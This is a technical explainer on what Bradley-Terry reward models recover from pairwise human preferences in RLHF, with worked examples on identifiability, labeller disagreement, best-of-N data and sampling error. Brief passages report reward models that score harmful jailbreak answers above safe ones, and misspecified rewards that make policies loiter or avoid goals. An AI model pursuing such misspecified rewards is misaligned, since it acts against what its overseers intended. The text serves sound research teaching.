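# Fitting reward functions from pairwise preferences: what the Bradley-Terry model recovers and why finite data may not yield the optimal policy

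## From comparisons to a policy: the setting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In the standard version, people look at two outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to many such choices, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success but most people recognise it when they see it, such as answering questions in a chat. An output can score well on the fitted reward without being good, and much of the theory concerns how large this mismatch can be.

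### One prompt, two answers

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A student asks a language model how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date. The other suggests telling the professor that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller (a person hired to judge outputs) picks the first. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. The row doesn't record how much better the winner was, or why.

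The usual reference for the full-scale procedure is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the pairs in those rankings. The reward model was a language model with six billion parameters, altered to output a single number instead of a next word. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the imitation-trained model to raise its expected score, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

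The score applies to the whole answer. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard method is to read the score at the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and discard what the network computes at every earlier token.

The procedure is clearly useful. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. These comparisons are evidence of improvement over a starting point, but they do not measure how close the trained model came to the best it could have done.

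### The vocabulary of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation in which the system makes a decision, and an action is what it does there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy, and the horizon T is the number of decisions in one episode.

Text fits these terms in two ways. The simpler one treats the prompt as the state and the entire answer as a single action, so that T = 1. Reinforcement-learning theorists call a one-decision problem of this kind a contextual bandit, and both Ouyang and colleagues and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, adopt that reading, though the latter also treat longer horizons. Alternatively each token is an action. The state is then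 the prompt plus everything written so far, and an answer of 300 tokens has T = 300. The same language model can be described either way, because the probability it gives to a whole answer y after a prompt x is a product over tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1)).

The choice of interpretation does not affect the generated text, but it matters a great deal for theorems whose error bounds grow with T.

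The true reward r*(x, y) is the score assumed to lie behind people's choices, and the learned reward r̂(x, y) is the estimate fitted to the data. "True" means only that r* describes the preferences of the group being modelled. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy: draw a prompt, let the policy answer, take r* of the result, and average. If π* is the policy with the highest J, then

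regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π).

Zhu and colleagues judge a learned reward by the regret of its greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest r̂. This is a sensible measure because the reward is learned in order to produce a policy. An error in r̂ adds no regret unless it changes which action ranks highest, in which case it may add a great deal.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Something has to connect the hidden score to the visible choices. Almost always this is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in reward:

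P(a person prefers A to B, given x) = σ(r*(x, A) − r*(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds.

One way to derive the formula is to assume that a person perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the difference between two of them has exactly the distribution that produces σ. Normally distributed errors give a different formula, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually fit data very similarly.

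The rate at which people disagree therefore gives information about the size of the reward gap. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every pair of answers had the same reward gap and that labellers chose independently. Two labellers who each pick the better answer with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. The implied gap is ln(0.84/0.16), or roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary from nearly tied to lopsided.

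The formula also restricts which preferences the model can represent. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and people must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which the model describes with n − 1 free numbers. For ten answers, nine numbers determine all 45 probabilities. The model cannot represent a cycle in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

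### From the likelihood to the loss

Suppose the data consist of n comparisons. In comparison i, the labeller saw prompt xᵢ and preferred answer wᵢ to answer lᵢ. For any candidate reward r, let dᵢ = r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ) be the winner's score minus the loser's. Under the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, the labeller prefers wᵢ to lᵢ with probability σ(dᵢ).

If the labels are independent once the pairs are fixed, the probability of the whole dataset is the product σ(d₁) × σ(d₂) × … × σ(dₙ). The maximum-likelihood estimate is the reward that makes this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and changing the sign turns the problem into a minimisation:

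L(r) = −Σᵢ log σ(dᵢ) = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−dᵢ)).

This is the comparison loss. (Many papers divide by n, which changes nothing about where the minimum lies.)

The independence assumption fits InstructGPT's data poorly. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, all from one person at one sitting. A ranking can never contain a cycle, whereas independent labels on the three pairs among three equally good answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, fitting the training labels at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

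The loss is the same as in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by modelling its log-odds as a function of some inputs. Here the outcome is "the labeller preferred A" and the log-odds are r(x, A) − r(x, B). If the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), with known features φ and unknown weights θ, then the log-odds equal θ·(φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)), and the model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors. It has no intercept, because swapping A and B must invert the odds. Replacing θ·φ with a neural network makes the reward function more flexible but does not change the loss, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences.

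Suppose that partway through training, the reward model scores the polite answer to the student's question 1.2 and the rude one 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model assigns probability σ(1) = 0.731 to the labeller's actual preference for the polite answer, and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller had preferred the rude answer, the gap would have been −1 and the loss 1.313. When the scores are equal, the loss is ln 2, about 0.693, and as *OR Else* (2026) notes, it approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's.

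Training lowers the loss by moving the two scores apart. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is −(1 − σ(d)), here −0.269, so a gradient step of size 1 taken directly on the scores raises the polite answer to 1.469 and lowers the rude one to −0.069. The new gap of 1.538 gives a loss of 0.195. If the rude answer had been labeled the better one, the slope would have been 0.731, and the step would have been larger and in the opposite direction. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both would not change it.

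### Where the model came from

The Bradley-Terry model is much older than its use in AI. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s as a way of rating chess players from incomplete tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while working on taste tests, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledges that Zermelo apparently proposed it first. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the relative odds of picking one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. Some papers therefore call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

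In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven. The pooled data showed little sign of a difference between the diets. When the analysis allowed each judge separate preferences, the total effect of diet was large, and Bradley attributed this to disagreement between the judges. Fitting a single reward to many people's preferences can hide the same kind of disagreement.

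Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the Bradley-Terry model to train modern neural-network policies. The policies played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and people compared one- to two-second video clips of their behaviour. A learned reward function gave each moment a reward, and the sum over a clip was the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers trained the reward function and the policy together, collecting new comparisons from the policy's latest behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

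Under plain Bradley-Terry, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but people sometimes choose wrongly even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore added to the formula a 10% chance that the person responds at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Five years later, InstructGPT used the same general method to train language models to follow instructions, but its published loss doesn't include this correction.

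The Bradley-Terry model is still widely used. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls it the predominant approach to learning from comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used Bradley-Terry reward models to guide the reinforcement learning of chat models deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

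### Three meanings of "the optimal policy"

Whether preference data can recover the optimal policy depends on what "optimal" means, and the literature uses the word for at least three different targets. Suppose we know the true reward exactly, so there is no estimation error, and the student's prompt has only two possible answers, the polite one with r* = 1 and the rude one with r* = 0.

The most demanding target is to maximise the true reward, J(π). The best policy gives the polite answer every time and has zero regret.

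RLHF as practised usually aims at something else. It maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the imitation-trained model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the weight β sets the price of moving. Say the reference model gives the polite answer only 10% of the time and β = 1. If the new policy gives it with probability p, the quantity to maximise is

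p − [p ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.9)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.1/0.9) + 1 = −1.197, so p = 0.23. This policy is optimal for the penalised objective, but its regret under the true reward is 0.77.

The remaining target is to match an expert, as the first step of InstructGPT does with written demonstrations. A policy meets this target when it reproduces the expert's probabilities, regardless of the reward they earn. If the expert chooses between the two answers with the same noise as a Bradley-Terry labeller, they pick the polite one 73% of the time. A perfect imitator then has a regret of 0.27 against the true reward and zero against the expert.

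So even with nothing left to estimate, the probability of the polite answer is 100%, 23% or 73%, depending on which of the three targets the policy meets. A policy that meets the penalised target exactly gives the rude answer to about three students in four, so a guarantee for one target does not carry over to the others without further argument.

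## What the comparison loss determines, and what it leaves open

A learned reward can be wrong because the dataset is small, but some errors would remain even with unlimited data. To see which ones, suppose labellers judge each pair in the dataset so many times that we know exactly what share of them prefers each answer.

### Reward gaps equal log-odds

Take two answers to one prompt, A and B. Let q be the share of labellers who prefer A, and let d = r(A) − r(B) be the gap under some candidate reward r. The average comparison loss on this pair is

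ℓ(d) = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d).

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − q, which increases with d. So for any q strictly between 0 and 1, the loss has exactly one minimum, where σ(d) = q. At that minimum, the gap d equals ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of the choice.

With many pairs, the loss has one such term per pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model with true reward r*, and r* is among the candidate rewards, then r* minimizes every term at once, so no other reward can have a lower total. Another reward can tie with r* only if it has the same gap as r* on every pair in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which gives no guarantee about pairs that nobody compared.

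In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which give choice probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88%. Rewards of 7, 6 and 5 have the same gaps, so they give the same probabilities and cannot be distinguished from the true rewards with any amount of comparison data. The model is therefore identifiable only up to an additive constant. Fang and colleagues list two common conventions for choosing the constant, which are to make the rewards sum to zero or to set the reward of one chosen item to zero.

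Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0, however, changes the predicted probabilities to 88%, 88% and 98%, which do not match the data. If labellers see the three pairs equally often, the average loss rises from 0.510 to 0.608.

### The noise sets the scale

Pairwise choices show how far apart two answers are only through how often people pick the worse one. Suppose the real probability of picking the better answer is σ(k × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward and k measures how consistent people are. A population with k = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 has the same choice probabilities as a population with k = 2 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The loss therefore recovers only the product of k and the reward, and the usual Bradley-Terry formula sets k to 1 by convention.

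This convention doesn't change the greedy policy, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking, but it does change the KL-penalised policy. In the late-assignment example, a reward gap of 1 led to a policy that gives the polite answer 23% of the time. With a gap of 2, ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.1/0.9) + 2 = −0.197, so the policy gives that answer 45% of the time. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so developers who tune β by experiment are partly correcting for an arbitrary scale.

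Perfectly consistent labellers would give less information than noisy ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a gamble. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But labellers who compare outcomes without error prefer the prize to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their choices do not show which action is better.

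Under Bradley-Terry noise, people would pick the safe outcome over the prize about 123 times in a million if the prize were 9, and about 17 times in a million if it were 11. Unlimited data would therefore distinguish the two cases, but in practice this would take a huge number of comparisons and a lot of trust in the exact shape of σ far out in its tail. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that such noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than noiseless ones, but cautions that the result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise.

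A dataset with only one judgement per pair doesn't directly show choice frequencies, so the reward model has to infer the size of each reward gap from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore adds other evidence of preference strength, such as the labeller's response time. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it matched the performance of a plain Bradley-Terry fit with 61–83% as much data.

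### Why the comparisons must connect

Suppose there are four answers. Labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. They prefer A to B 73% of the time and C to D 73% of the time. Three sets of rewards for A, B, C and D all fit these choices perfectly: 1, 0, 1 and 0; 1, 0, 11 and 10; and 11, 10, 1 and 0. B is 11 points worse than C in the second set and 9 points better in the third. The greedy policy picks C under the second set and A under the third.

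In the comparison graph, each answer is a node, and an edge joins any two answers that labellers compared. The graph is connected if a path of edges links every pair of answers. The loss then determines the reward difference between any two answers, because it fixes the difference across each edge and these differences add up along a path. If the graph has several disconnected pieces, a separate constant can be added to the rewards in each piece without changing the loss. Fang and colleagues therefore call a connected graph necessary for a global ranking.

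A fitting program gives no warning of the problem. Developers often add a small penalty on squared rewards to keep training stable, which would make the program return values close to 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A and C would then look tied, although no labeller compared them.

Shared features can make rewards comparable across the pieces. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each answer, the comparisons determine all the weights when the feature differences within the compared pairs span feature space. The weights then determine how B's reward compares with C's. A neural network can generalise between pieces in a similar way. But the ranking of B and C then depends on the assumption that the same features matter in the same way in both pieces.

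### One constant per prompt

Labellers of chat data only compare answers that share a prompt, so the comparison graph has at least one connected component per prompt. Even a perfect fit therefore recovers only r*(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) can be a different number for each prompt x.

The standard policies are unaffected by c(x). The greedy policy chooses among answers to one prompt, and c(x) adds the same amount to all of them. For the KL-penalised policy, the objective at prompt x is

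Σ_y π(y | x) [r(x, y) + c(x)] − β × KL(π(· | x), π_ref(· | x)),

where π_ref is the reference policy. The probabilities π(y | x) sum to 1, so c(x) adds exactly c(x) to the objective whatever the policy does. It lifts the whole curve without moving the peak. If we add 5 to the rewards of both answers to the late-assignment question, the optimal policy still gives the polite one 23% of the time. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on the same cancellation.

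The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts. If a developer discards every training example that scores below 2, the set of discarded examples depends partly on c(x), which the comparisons do not determine.

The answers to a single prompt can also form separate pieces, and these are more dangerous. An answer that labellers never compared with any other is a piece of its own, as nearly every possible answer is. Even unlimited judgements on the existing pairs would give no direct information about such an answer, so its score depends on how the network generalises from other answers.

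### Tasks with several steps

In tasks with several steps, such as the video-clip experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people's choices depend on sums of rewards. Comparisons of sums leave the step rewards less determined than comparisons of single actions would, because different step rewards can add up to the same total.

The best-understood freedom of this kind is potential shaping. Assign a number Φ(s) to each state, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. Then replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

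R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the discount factor γ says how much a reward one step later counts (γ = 1 means no discounting). With γ = 1, summing along a trajectory cancels every intermediate Φ, because the agent gains Φ(s) on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a complete episode the total return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ is the same for every starting state, all complete trajectories shift by the same amount and no comparison between them changes. The optimal policies stay the same too.

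For example, a robot starts in a hallway, goes into either the kitchen or the study, and finishes there. The kitchen route earns 0 and then 1, and the study route earns 0 twice. Shaping the reward with Φ(kitchen) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 everywhere else makes the kitchen route earn 0.5 and then 0.5. The route totals are still 1 and 0, so comparing whole routes cannot reveal the change. Comparing first steps can, because people would split evenly between them under the original reward but prefer the step into the kitchen 62% of the time under the shaped one.

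Skalse and colleagues show that when people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state. These comparisons don't determine the rewards of transitions that no trajectory can reach, which will matter if the environment changes and the transitions become reachable. They also show that comparisons of trajectory fragments of every length determine the reward on every possible transition.

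The second result relies on the permitted fragments including an empty one, whose return is zero. Comparing a single transition with the empty fragment gives the transition's own reward, with no constant left over. Real experiments don't ask people to compare a video clip with no clip at all. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when the fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

Experimenters usually show clips of equal length, in which case the comparison loss doesn't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. Adding c per step raises the total reward of both n-step clips by nc, so the difference between them stays the same. This is harmless if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because every policy's total rises equally, but it can do a lot of harm if the policy influences when the episode ends.

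Suppose finishing a task takes 2 steps and returns 1, while loitering takes 10 steps and returns 0, so finishing is better. Equal-length comparisons cannot rule out a reward function that adds 0.2 per step. Under that function, finishing returns 1.4 and loitering returns 2.0, so the optimal policy loiters. Any per-step constant c above 0.125 reverses the choice, because 10c then exceeds 1 + 2c.

Knox and colleagues give a starker case, a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If that reward becomes +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. They report that the standard method performed catastrophically in such grid worlds unless they corrected for the constant. They think this may be partly why Christiano and colleagues and others force every episode to have a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues also normalized their learned rewards to have zero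 mean, partly because the comparisons don't determine the additive constant. Normalizing picks one constant, but the comparisons don't establish that it is right for a task of variable length.

Comparing clips that finish the task at different times can solve the problem. Suppose ten-step clips keep running after the task ends, with a reward of exactly zero at every later step. The constant then adds 2c to the total reward of a clip that finishes in two steps and 10c to that of a clip that loiters throughout, so people's choices between them carry information about c. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding segment pairs that bear on the constant led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset it tested.

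This difficulty mostly doesn't affect chat models. When the whole answer counts as one action, there is only one step and the free constant is c(x). If a developer gives each token its own reward and sums them, a constant added to every token's reward would favour long answers, but the comparisons do constrain that constant because the two answers in a pair usually differ in length.

### When people do not follow the model

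There are good reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet, and in the second, it avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because the reward function penalizes only the scrape, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues also collected human preferences in a simulated delivery task. A model based on how far a clip's decisions fell short of the best available ones predicted those preferences better than a model based on total reward.

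An error of this sort can be harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge decisions in this way, the standard loss recovers the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. Even if developers mistake this for a reward, the action with the highest optimal advantage is still the best action.

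Pukdee and colleagues give a general account of what the loss recovers. Let q be the true share preferring A to B, whatever its origin, and let p = σ(d) be the model's prediction. The average loss on the pair splits into two parts:

ℓ(d) = H(q) + KL(q, p),

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far the prediction is from the truth. H(q) doesn't depend on the reward. Minimising the total loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model that lies closest to people's real preferences, with each pair's distance weighted by how often it appears in the data. In geometric terms, the loss projects the true preferences onto the Bradley-Terry family.

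Setting the slope of the total loss to zero shows that each answer's predicted number of wins under the projection, summed over all its comparisons, equals its actual number. The predicted number of wins against a particular opponent may still be wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the projection the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards fitted to both versions were close to the common target. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones. More data would reduce the first error, but the second cannot fall to zero because no reward reproduces the altered preferences.

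The weights can matter a lot when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If labellers see the three pairs equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.611 for a model that predicted the real probabilities.

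If labellers see the pairs A-B and B-C ten times as often as C-A, the best fit puts A about 0.63 above B, and B about 0.63 above C. It predicts that 78% of people prefer A to C, when 30% do. The greedy policy chooses A. If A-B is the rare pair instead, it chooses B, and if B-C is the rare pair, it chooses C. People's preferences are identical in all three cases, so whoever decides how often each pair is shown in effect decides which answer the policy chooses.

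So when do preferences fit the model? Pukdee and colleagues give a condition on how the data arise: for a given prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer are independent draws. Let p₊(y) be the probability that y appears as the winner and p₋(y) the probability that it appears as the loser. Among the comparisons between A and B, the odds that A is the winner are

p₊(A)p₋(B) / (p₊(B)p₋(A)).

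The odds that A beats B are the ratio of p₊(A)/p₋(A) to p₊(B)/p₋(B), so a Bradley-Terry model with r(y) = ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) reproduces them exactly. For example, if A makes up 60% of winners and 20% of losers, and B makes up 30% of each, the odds are 3 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The Bradley-Terry model holds if the winning and losing answers are independent, but it can also hold when they are not. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula on randomly drawn pairs, the model is exactly right, yet winners and losers are dependent because whether an answer wins depends on its opponent. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that whenever preferences fit the model, some independent dataset has the same preference probabilities. They suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one.

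### Labellers who want different things

Disagreement between labellers is also a common source of misfit. Suppose half of the labellers rank terse answers above medium ones and medium ones above detailed ones, and the other half have the opposite ranking. If each labeller follows their own ranking without error, the labellers split 50–50 on every pair, and all three kinds of answer get the same reward.

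Suppose both groups value their favourite answer at 10, their least favourite at 0 and the medium answer at 9. The medium answer is worth 9 on average and the others 5, but the learned reward scores all three equally. If both groups valued the medium answer at 1 instead, they would make the same choices, and the learned reward would be the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that when a hidden factor such as the labeller's identity affects the choices, even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the ranking of options by average value.

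They also identify what the loss recovers in its place, which is the ranking by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer from the pool, and it is equivalent to a well-known voting rule. The proof is short. Assume that labellers see all pairs equally often, that the reward function is unrestricted, and that a small penalty on squared rewards guarantees a minimum. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. At the minimum, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

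Σ_j σ(r̂(i) − r̂(j)) = Σ_j q(i, j),

where q(i, j) is the share of people who prefer i to j, and each answer has a 50% chance against itself. The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of answers. The left-hand side is a single increasing function evaluated at r̂(i), so a higher reward goes with a higher Borda count and vice versa. The penalty adds a positive multiple of r̂(i) to the left-hand side, which preserves the argument.

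This can overrule a majority. Suppose 55% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while everyone prefers B to C. On average, A wins 55% of the time against its two rivals, and B wins 72.5%. If we fix A's reward at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C, so the greedy policy gives B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this as a known property of the Borda rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. If we remove C from the dataset, A wins, so the choice between A and B depends on whether the data include C, even though everyone ranks C below B.

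The learned reward can also follow the majority's preference when average utility favours the minority's. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom have high incomes. The users judge whether answers should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose high-income users make up 80% of the total and find the information slightly annoying, with a utility of −1, while it has a utility of 10 for the rest. Mentioning the grant then has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the choices go against it, so the learned reward is higher for leaving it out, by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

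Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking learned from pooled data still agrees with the ranking by average value if the hidden factor adds the same kind of random noise to every option, independently. The exact Borda result requires uniformly sampled pairs. This is unrealistic for chat, where the possible answers are endless and the model that generates them changes during training.

Their experiment with real data shows that the effect is large enough to matter. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they trained reward models without including the criterion in the input. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these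 prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for the model trained on the combined data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. Ranking answers by a very low percentile of that distribution reduced the 25% to 13% in the best case, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. They tested how reward models rank prepared answers, but did not go on to train a chatbot.

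### What best-of-N data teach a reward model

Developers now often build comparisons by sampling N answers from a language model, asking a judge (a person or another model) to pick the best one, and pairing it with one of the rejected answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward the comparison loss produces from such a dataset, assuming the judge always picks the answer with the highest true reward.

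The clean case is one where the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the same language model. Winners and losers are then independent, and the log-ratio formula applies. The learned reward is

ln(P_N(y | x) / P_base(y | x)) + c(x),

where P_base is the language model's distribution over answers and P_N is the distribution of the best of N draws. This reward always ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. The sizes of the gaps are another matter.

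Suppose a model gives three answers with equal probability, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With N = 2, the judge picks the answer with reward 0 in 1/9 of cases, the one with reward 1 in 3/9 and the one with reward 2 in 5/9. Dividing each of these probabilities by 1/3 and taking logarithms gives the learned rewards, with a gap of 1.10 between the worst and middle answers and 0.51 between the middle and top answers. With N = 4 the gaps are 2.71 and 1.47, while the true gaps are both 1. If the true rewards were 0, 1 and 100, the learned rewards would be the same, because the judge reports only which answer is best.

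The greedy policy picks the top answer under any of these rewards, but the KL-penalised policy depends on the size of the reward gaps. With β = 1, the log-odds between any two answers under the optimal policy equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap. If the reference policy is the model that produced the data, the true reward leads to a policy that gives the top answer 67% of the time. The learned reward gives 56% for N = 2 and 80% for N = 4. In both cases the policy reproduces the best-of-N distribution, so the developer's choice of N partly determines how strongly the policy favours high-reward answers, which β is meant to control.

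The gaps also depend on the language model that generates the answers. Pukdee and colleagues show that for large N, the gap between two answers grows roughly in proportion to N, and grows faster when the model generates more answers that rank between them. Two answers can therefore be far apart mainly because the model generates many answers of intermediate quality.

In practice, developers usually take the rejected answer from the same batch of N, choosing either a random one or the worst. The winner then always has the higher true reward, so each pair has a choice probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the log-odds are infinite. Widening the reward gaps always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum unless the rewards are bounded. If the candidate rewards are bounded and form a convex set, the best fit approaches that of the independent case as N grows. The mean squared difference between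 the two fits' reward gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for a random reject, and it shrinks exponentially for the worst one. Real training runs have no explicit bound of this kind, so the scale of the learned reward depends on choices such as how strongly developers penalise large weights and when they stop training.

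## How accurate the reward is with finitely many comparisons

The previous results assumed that we know exactly what share of people prefers each answer. Real datasets contain counts, which vary by chance, so the fitted reward varies too. An example with two answers is enough to show most of the difficulties.

### One pair, judged many times

Suppose n labellers compare A with B, and each prefers A with probability p. The fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed share p̂, or ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). The share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and near p the log-odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the share. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the fitted gap:

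SE ≈ 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is 0.23 when p = 0.73 (a true gap of 1) and 1.0 when p = 0.99 (a true gap of 4.6). Estimating the larger gap as precisely as the smaller one would take about 2,000 comparisons. The Fisher information of a comparison is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when people split evenly and approaches zero as their choice becomes predictable.

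A wide reward gap is hard to measure, but it is easy to tell which of the two answers is better. At p = 0.99, a single labeller picks the better answer 99% of the time. If only 55% of people prefer A, the gap is 0.2, and it takes about 400 comparisons before a gap of that size is two standard errors above zero.

The standard error is also an approximation, and a poor one at p = 0.99. A has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of winning all 100 comparisons, in which case the observed share is 1 and the fitted gap is infinite. The fitted gap is 4.6 if A loses once and 3.9 if it loses twice.

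### When no finite estimate exists

With more than two answers, the estimate can be infinite even if every answer has both won and lost. Zermelo and later Lester Ford proved that a unique finite estimate exists if and only if, however we split the answers into two groups, each group contains an answer that has beaten one in the other group. This is usually called Ford's condition.

To see why, suppose no answer in one group ever beat an answer in the other. Adding a constant to every score in the unbeaten group leaves the gaps inside each group alone and widens every gap between them in the winner's favour. The loss falls, and it keeps falling as the constant grows. (If the groups never met, the loss stays flat and the estimate isn't unique.)

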